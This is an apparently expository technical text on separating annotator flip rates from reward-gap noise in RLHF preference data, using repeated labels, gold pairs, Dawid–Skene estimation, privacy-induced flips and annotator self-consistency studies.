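At moderate gaps, all four causes could look like a constant flip rate of 5% to 7%. At very wide gaps, the apparent rate falls if the cause is mixed sensitivity or Cauchy noise. A developer can check for this fall by estimating ε separately for pairs with moderate gaps and pairs with wide ones. The test can't distinguish constant flips from some annotators answering at random whatever the gap, because random answers are equivalent to constant flips at half the rate.

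Knowing who gave each label helps separate the flip rate from reward scale, even when each pair has only one label. A developer could fit a separate multiplier for each annotator, as Hosseini and colleagues do, and then check whether errors remain at wide reward gaps.

The materials study used one scale and one flip rate for all its experts, so differences between experts may have contributed to the 5%. One result hints that these differences matter. A generator guided by all 3,504 votes won 55% of blind comparisons with the original generator, while one guided by the 1,172 votes that passed a quality check won 65%. The check excluded an expert who often disagreed with the others. The evidence is modest, because the difference is about 2.2 standard errors and one of the study's authors judged all the comparisons alone. Still, it suggests that including a constant flip rate in the training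 loss did not fully compensate for whatever was wrong with the excluded votes.

Divided tastes are the hardest alternative to rule out, because a small group with exactly opposite preferences looks just like accidental flips when the labels are pooled. Annotator identities make it possible to distinguish the two. Suppose 20 annotators each label 100 pairs with wide gaps. If 5% of labels are accidentally flipped, about 5 of each person's labels will contradict the fitted gaps. If instead one annotator has opposite preferences, nearly all of that person's labels will contradict the fitted gaps, and almost none of the others' will.

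Real differences in taste are rarely so complete. Annotators who prefer brief answers and annotators who prefer thorough ones may disagree about many pairs but agree that a correct answer is better than a useless one. Their disagreement would create an error floor on pairs that differ mainly in length, but not on pairs that differ mainly in correctness. Accidental clicks would affect both kinds of pair equally. Comparing the two error rates could separate taste from accident, provided the reward model is accurate on both kinds of pair.

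## What repeated labels and gold labels add

With one label per pair, developers have to infer the flip rate ε from how labels vary across pairs, and their estimate depends on the assumed choice curve and the reward model's accuracy. Repeated labels and gold labels can help. Repeated labels are several independent labels of the same pair of responses. Gold labels are those that developers take as correct, either because experts supplied them or because someone built the pair so that one response was known to be better. Gold labels on very easy pairs measure the error floor almost directly. Repeated labels are less useful than they seem, because their value depends on what stays the same from one label to the next.

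### Three labels of the same pair

Suppose 70% of single labels favor the first response in a group of pairs, and ε is 0.1. Two different processes could produce this.

With fresh choices, each annotator makes a new Bradley–Terry choice and then flips it with probability 0.1. The first response wins the choice 75% of the time, so it wins the recorded label 70% of the time (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7). With a shared choice, all annotators of a pair start from the same underlying choice, which is the first response in 75% of pairs, and each annotator independently flips it with probability 0.1.

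| Labels for the first response, out of three | Fresh choices | Shared choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 18.3% |

All three labels agree on 37% of pairs with fresh choices and on 73% with a shared choice.

When annotators share the same underlying choice, they disagree only if someone's label is flipped. Three labels then all agree with probability 1 − 3ε(1 − ε), where ε is the flip rate, so an agreement rate of 0.73 gives ε = 0.1. If each annotator instead makes a fresh choice, we can estimate only the combined probability, 0.7, from the labels. A reward gap of 0.85 with no flips gives the same percentages as a gap of 1.10 with 10% flips, so even a thousand labels per pair wouldn't tell us which is correct. Mistakenly applying the agreement formula to fresh choices would give ε = 0.3, because it treats every ordinary Bradley–Terry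 error as a flip.

High agreement doesn't prove that annotators share an underlying choice. Annotators who make fresh choices and never flip would also agree on 73% of pairs if three quarters of the pairs had a gap of 2.2 and the rest a gap of −2.2. A better test is to calculate ε from agreement separately for pairs with small and large gaps. If annotators share a choice and flip at a constant rate, the result is the same for both. If they make fresh choices and the true ε is 10%, the calculated ε falls from 31.5% at a gap of 1 to 10.5% at a gap of 5.

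A shared choice is plausible when the choice depends on a fact, such as whether one of two solutions contains an arithmetic error. It is less plausible when annotators compare two good poems, because neither choice is right or wrong.

With fresh choices, repeated labels still help if developers collect them on related pairs. The formula for κ² in the previous section recovers ε from the label shares of three responses compared with one another. Developers can measure those shares directly from repeated labels, so they no longer risk mistaking a reward model's errors for flips.

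### Estimating error rates without the answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their application was patient records. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, set out the model in three parts:

1. Each item has one true category.
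2. Each category has a prevalence, the share of items that belong to it.
3. Each annotator has a table of probabilities for giving each label to an item of each true category.

In a preference dataset, the true category would be which response is better. If annotator k is equally likely to make an error whichever response is better, the table of k's error rates reduces to a single flip rate ε_k.

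Agreement between annotators can determine these rates. Let κ_k = 1 − 2ε_k, where ε_k is annotator k's flip rate. If annotators j and k flip labels independently and agree on a share a of pairs, then 2a − 1 = κ_jκ_k. Suppose three annotators have flip rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The first agrees with the second on 86% of pairs and with the third on 77%, while the second and third agree on 74%. The values of 2a − 1 are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For the first annotator, κ_1² = 0.72 × 0.54/0.48 = 0.81, so κ_1 is 0.9 and the flip rate is 5%. Two annotators would not be enough, because they give only one agreement rate for two unknown flip rates.

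Larger datasets need an iterative method, for which Dawid and Skene used the EM algorithm. It starts with a provisional estimate of the true categories, uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, then re-estimates the categories, giving more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose category 1, but the estimated probability that it is correct is only 11%, because the annotator who disagrees is the most reliable and category 2 is four times as common. If both categories were equally common, as they roughly are when developers shuffle the order of the responses, the probability would rise to 34%, but the reliable annotator would still outweigh the other two.

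The Dawid–Skene method assumes that annotators' errors are independent once we know the true category. Near ties violate this assumption because they are difficult for everyone. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 0.5, the other half have a gap of 4, and nobody flips labels. The implicit error rates are 37.8% and 1.8%, averaging 19.8%, and two annotators disagree on 25.3% of pairs. A constant flip rate of about 14.8% would produce the same disagreement, so the method assigns that rate to annotators who never flip labels. That rate is also lower than their actual average error rate of 19.8%.

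Passonneau and Carpenter describe a similar problem in a collection of texts where annotators marked names. The annotators tended to miss the same difficult names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model by giving each item its own difficulty, discriminativeness and guessability. This is more realistic for preferences, but if every pair can have its own difficulty, a lopsided vote can again reflect either a wide gap with some flips or a narrower gap without them.

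### When three labels are enough

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, study classification where the probabilities of mislabeling can vary by item and category. They prove that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to determine these probabilities, up to swapping the names of the categories. The labels must be independent given the item and its true category, share the same error probabilities, and carry some information about the true category. With two categories, a label carries no information if the two flip rates add up to 1.

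Two labels per comparison are too few to determine the three unknowns in a preference dataset: the probability p that the underlying choice favors the first response, the flip rate when it does, and the flip rate when it doesn't. The number of votes for the first response gives only two independent frequencies with two labels, but three with three labels.

For example, p = 0.75 with both flip rates at 10% predicts that a single label favors the first response 70% of the time and that two labels both favor it 61% of the time. Setting p = 0.8 with flip rates of 12.7% and 0.7% predicts the same two percentages. A third label is needed to distinguish the two cases, since all three labels favor the first response 54.7% of the time in the first case and 53.3% in the second. If the two flip rates are known to be equal, two labels are enough. In the shared-choice example, two annotators disagree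 on 18% of pairs, and solving 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.18 gives a flip rate of ε = 0.1.

Liu and colleagues give an example of two cases that a single label can't distinguish. In the first, an item certainly belongs to a category and its label is flipped 30% of the time. In the second, the item belongs to the category with probability 0.7, and its label is flipped 10% of the time if it belongs and 23.3% of the time if it doesn't. Either way, the item is labeled as belonging 70% of the time. With three labels per item, all three would agree 37% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second.

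The theorem doesn't help when repeated labels are independent Bradley–Terry choices. If three such labels each favor the first response with probability 0.7, the theorem's model fits them perfectly by assuming that the first response is certainly the true preference and that 30% of labels are flipped. That flip rate is correct only if ordinary choice noise counts as flipping.

They also consider borrowing labels from similar items when each item has only one. This works if an item and its two nearest neighbors share a true category. They cite earlier experiments in which more than 99% of items met this condition when similarity was measured with a model trained on clean labels. With a model trained on noisy labels, the figure was mostly around 80% or higher. The method is poorly suited to near ties, because two very similar pairs can have gaps of 0.2 and −0.2, so that the first response is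 better in one pair and the second is better in the other.

### Pairs with a known better response

On a gold pair, every label is either right or wrong. Let s be the implicit error rate at the pair's reward gap and e the observed error rate. Then e = ε + (1 − 2ε)s, which gives

ε = (e − s)/(1 − 2s).

At a gap of 5, the logistic error rate s is 0.7%. If annotators get 6% of the labels wrong, the flip rate ε is about 5.4%. With 500 labels, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with flip rates from roughly 3.3% to 7.5%.

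A gold label shows which response is better but not by how much. If the true gap were 3 instead of 5, the same 6% error rate would give an added flip rate ε of 1.4%, and at a gap of 2.75, choice noise alone would explain the errors. Developers should therefore use pairs so lopsided that choice noise is negligible, such as a good answer and an answer to a different question. At a gap of 8, the error rate from choice noise, s, is 0.03%, so even a considerable mistake about the gap hardly affects the estimate of ε.

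Developers choose gold pairs that are easy. Easy pairs suit measuring an error floor, but the flip rate may be different on hard pairs. Annotators may mix up the two responses more often when both are long. They may also pay extra attention when they recognize a test.

The difference matters when developers use the gold estimate to correct other labels. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the first response in an ordinary pair. Plain Bradley–Terry gives a reward gap of 1.39. Correcting with the gold flip rate of 5.4% raises it to 1.63, but if the true flip rate on that pair were 15%, the gap would be 2.56. Harder gold pairs, such as two long proofs with a mistake planted in one, don't fully solve this, because when annotators choose the flawed proof, we can't tell whether they mixed up the two proofs or never noticed the mistake.

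The gold labels may contain errors too. If experts are wrong on 3% of pairs and annotators independently flip 5% of their labels, the two will disagree 7.7% of the time. Choosing gold pairs on which the first few annotators were unanimous biases the estimated flip rate downward, unless developers count only later labels.

Gold pairs have an advantage over ordinary repeated labels because developers can build them so that tastes should not differ. For example, one of the two responses can answer the wrong question. Hardly anyone sincerely prefers such a response, so most errors on the pair must come from slips or inattention. If each label is linked to its annotator, developers can also use gold pairs to tell whether everyone slips occasionally or a few people answer at random. A pooled error rate of 6% could mean that every annotator has a 6% flip rate or that 12% of them are guessing. On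 20 gold pairs, an annotator with a 6% flip rate makes about one mistake, while someone who guesses makes about ten.

### Judging responses one at a time

Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of a Gaussian reward model, in which each response has its own mean reward r and standard deviation s. Fang and colleagues prove that adding two anchor labels per response is enough to determine it. One label records whether the response's quality is above a low threshold τ₁, and the other records whether it is above a high threshold τ₂.

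Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal cumulative distribution function equals the probabilities of passing the two thresholds. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. A response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes the first 69% of the time and the second 31% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

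Anchor labels don't identify a flip rate, because the proof assumes that no answers are flipped. If 10% of the answers about the first response were flipped, it would appear to pass the thresholds 77% and 23% of the time, and the formula would give a standard deviation of 1.34 instead of 1. A third threshold could reveal the mistake. With a threshold of 4, the fitted model would predict a pass rate of 1.2%, but flips would raise the observed rate to 10.1%.

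In their experiments, Fang and colleagues constructed the anchor labels from the scores of other reward models and from language models or people acting as judges. The fitted standard deviations therefore partly reflect the scoring method. Their method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences. This is evidence that it trains better reward models, but it doesn't measure how often annotators make mistakes.

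### Flips added on purpose

Some flips have a known rate because a computer makes them. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study randomized response, which protects annotators' privacy by reversing each label with probability 1/(1 + e^b) before anyone else sees it, where b is the privacy budget. Anyone who reads the label then can't be sure what the annotator chose. A budget of 2.2 gives a flip rate of 10%, and a budget of 1 gives 27%.

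The choice of training loss matters even when the flip rate is known. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, their error bound for the flip likelihood holds only if the flip rate is below the model's implicit error rate at the widest reward gap it allows. If gaps can be as large as 4, the flip rate must be below 1.8%. They propose another loss, which equals the rDPO loss up to a constant factor, and prove a bound for any flip rate below one half. They also prove that flips unavoidably reduce accuracy, whatever the method, and that this reduction grows as the privacy budget shrinks.

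Deliberate flips combine with the mistakes annotators already make. If the program reverses 10% of labels and the total error floor is 14%, the annotators' own flip rate h satisfies 0.1 + 0.8h = 0.14, so h is 5%. Developers can also test an estimation method on real labels by reversing a random 10% of them. If the method estimated a flip rate of 5% on the original labels, it should now estimate 14%. A method that fails this test is unreliable, but even if it passes, the original 5% could still come from annotators with opposite preferences rather than from mistakes.

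### Asking the same annotator again

Repeated labels from one person can separate stable disagreement from other noise. The table covers the three possible causes of a 70% majority described in the opening section.

| Cause of the 70% majority | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives two different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of annotators always prefer the first response | 42% | 0% |
| Every annotator prefers it on 70% of occasions | 42% | 42% |
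| Everyone always prefers it, but 30% of clicks are slips | 42% | 42% |

Relabeling identifies consistent differences in taste, but it can't separate slips from changes of mind on a single pair. Economists who study trembles face the same difficulty. In the model of Harless and Camerer, a person who departs from a settled preference 10% of the time gives different answers to a repeated question 18% of the time. A Bradley–Terry chooser with no trembles also gives different answers 18% of the time when the reward gap is 2.2. Repeated answers distinguish the two only on pairs with wider gaps. Annotators may also remember their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

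Psychologists can measure lapses more easily because they test one observer on trials too easy to get wrong through poor perception. A lapse rate above zero on these trials is an error floor, and it can't come from disagreement between people because there is only one observer. But the rate applies only to that task. People comparing two long responses can skim them, which isn't possible when judging which of two lights is brighter.

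Response times can also help distinguish slips from close calls. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the shape of the choice noise, as long as people decide faster when the difference in value is larger. Suppose 10% of labels on a pair favor the worse response. If the reward gap is 2.2 and nobody slips, annotators should take longer than they do on pairs with very wide gaps. If the gap is very wide and the errors are accidental clicks, they should decide about as quickly as on other easy pairs. Annotators who don't read the responses will also be fast. Those who do read spend most of their time reading when the responses come from a language model, so the comparison needs pairs of similar length.

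Many datasets don't support these tests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the RLHF datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, but don't reliably identify the annotator. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### How consistent annotators are with themselves

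*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines two datasets in which the same annotator sometimes scored two very similar items. In PRISM, people scored responses from language models, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were, both on scales up to 100. The annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points for 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

These figures don't translate directly into error rates for comparisons. An annotator who scores two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next is inconsistent by 20 points but prefers the same response both times. The similar items in PluriHarms were also worded differently, so some of the differences in scores may have been reasonable.

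The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same annotator had scored an identical response to an identical prompt differently. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as answers with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Only four looked like measurement failures, such as an annotator who seemed not to have read the response carefully. This suggests that measurement failures account for a small part of the inconsistency, but the classification relies on the researchers' reading of each case. The 44 cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart.

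The closest thing to an error floor comes from four pairs of PluriHarms prompts in which one prompt should be clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of 392 observations, the annotator scored the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. This is evidence that people sometimes make large reversals, but the researchers decided which prompt was worse, and an annotator might sincerely disagree. With only four pairs, one debatable choice by the researchers could account for much of the figure. The data also don't show whether the rate would stay at 7.9% for more lopsided pairs, as it would if the flip rate were constant.

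In PluriHarms, annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts. A single flip rate can't reproduce a shift in one direction like this. But the scale itself may explain part of the relationship, because an annotator who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to vary.

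The researchers also report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation. So developers can't expect to remove the problem by screening out a few careless people. But annotators who pass attention checks can still slip occasionally, and none of these results shows whether inconsistencies on wide-gap comparisons are slips or changes of mind.

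### Agreement and the strength of preference

Datasets with several annotators per pair could show whether disagreement disappears as the difference in quality grows. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) describe one of the most detailed of these datasets in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They asked three to five annotators to compare each pair on a six-level scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Annotators could reject both responses but couldn't declare a tie. They also rated the helpfulness of each response separately, which gives a second measure of the difference in quality.

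Preference strength and helpfulness difference were closely related, with a correlation of 0.90. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% came with a helpfulness difference of 3 or 4 points, while 58% of the slight preferences came with a difference of 1. Annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases where the responses had the same helpfulness score. These results support the idea that labels become more decisive as the gap in helpfulness widens.

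Wang and colleagues' preference data can't show whether there is an error floor, because their procedure removes evidence of slips. They calculated each pair's preference from its three most similar labels and excluded the pair if those labels were too far apart. Suppose annotators compare a good response with a useless one. If four annotators give the labels 3, 3, 3 and −3, the procedure drops the −3. If only three label the pair and they give 3, 3 and −3, it excludes the pair. Wang and colleagues excluded 10% of pairs this way, but that figure combines slips with real disagreement.

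Filtering also explains much of the improvement in their agreement statistic, since choosing the most similar labels would increase agreement even if annotators had answered at random. The statistic, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements most, was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after this filtering, and 0.878 after they also removed pairs with an overall preference of zero.

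The raw kappa of 0.489 still gives a rough upper limit on the rate of independent flips. If annotators agreed perfectly on the strength of every preference and erred only by reversing its direction at a constant rate ε, kappa would be about (1 − 2ε)², so ε would have to be 15%. Since annotators surely also disagree about strength and have different tastes, the actual rate of reversals is probably well below that. The limit is consistent with a flip rate of 5%, like the one estimated in the materials study, but equally consistent with zero.

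The split votes that Fang and colleagues note in MultiPref and HelpSteer3 aren't evidence of a floor either, since many may come from near ties. It would be more useful to measure how often held-out labels disagree with the majority on the most lopsided pairs.

An annotator's stated strength of preference is an imperfect substitute for the reward gap, since one person's "slightly better" may be another's "better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10 under Bradley–Terry. The 75% is a proposed definition, not a measurement of what annotators mean.

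Their model also assumes that an annotator's graded answers average out to the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 80%, a three-level label could be a win (worth 1) 60% of the time and a tie (worth 0.5) 40% of the time. Its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary label, so fewer labels are needed to estimate the share equally precisely. But like repeated fresh choices, graded labels can be used to estimate only the combined probability, not to separate ε from the reward gap.

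### Checking a reward model at wide gaps

Developers can also look for a floor by testing a reward model's calibration, which means comparing its predicted probabilities with held-out labels. As the previous section showed, the model's own mistakes can look like flips in this test. Pairs with known answers give an idea of how common those mistakes are. Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a designated better response. Two versions of their ordinary Bradley–Terry model chose the better response in 97.5% and 98.9% of chat pairs that compared a good response with a bad one, and in 80.3% and 82.9% of pairs that compared a good response with a great one.

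Even on fairly easy pairs, these models misordered between 1.1% and 2.5%. If a reward model misorders 2.5% of wide-gap pairs, independently of the annotators' errors, and 6% of labels contradict it, the annotators' flip rate would be about 3.7%. This correction is approximate because RewardBench's pairs differ from those that developers give to annotators, and some of its designated answers may be wrong. Developers could measure the two error rates separately by building gold pairs from their own prompts and giving them to both the reward model and the annotators.
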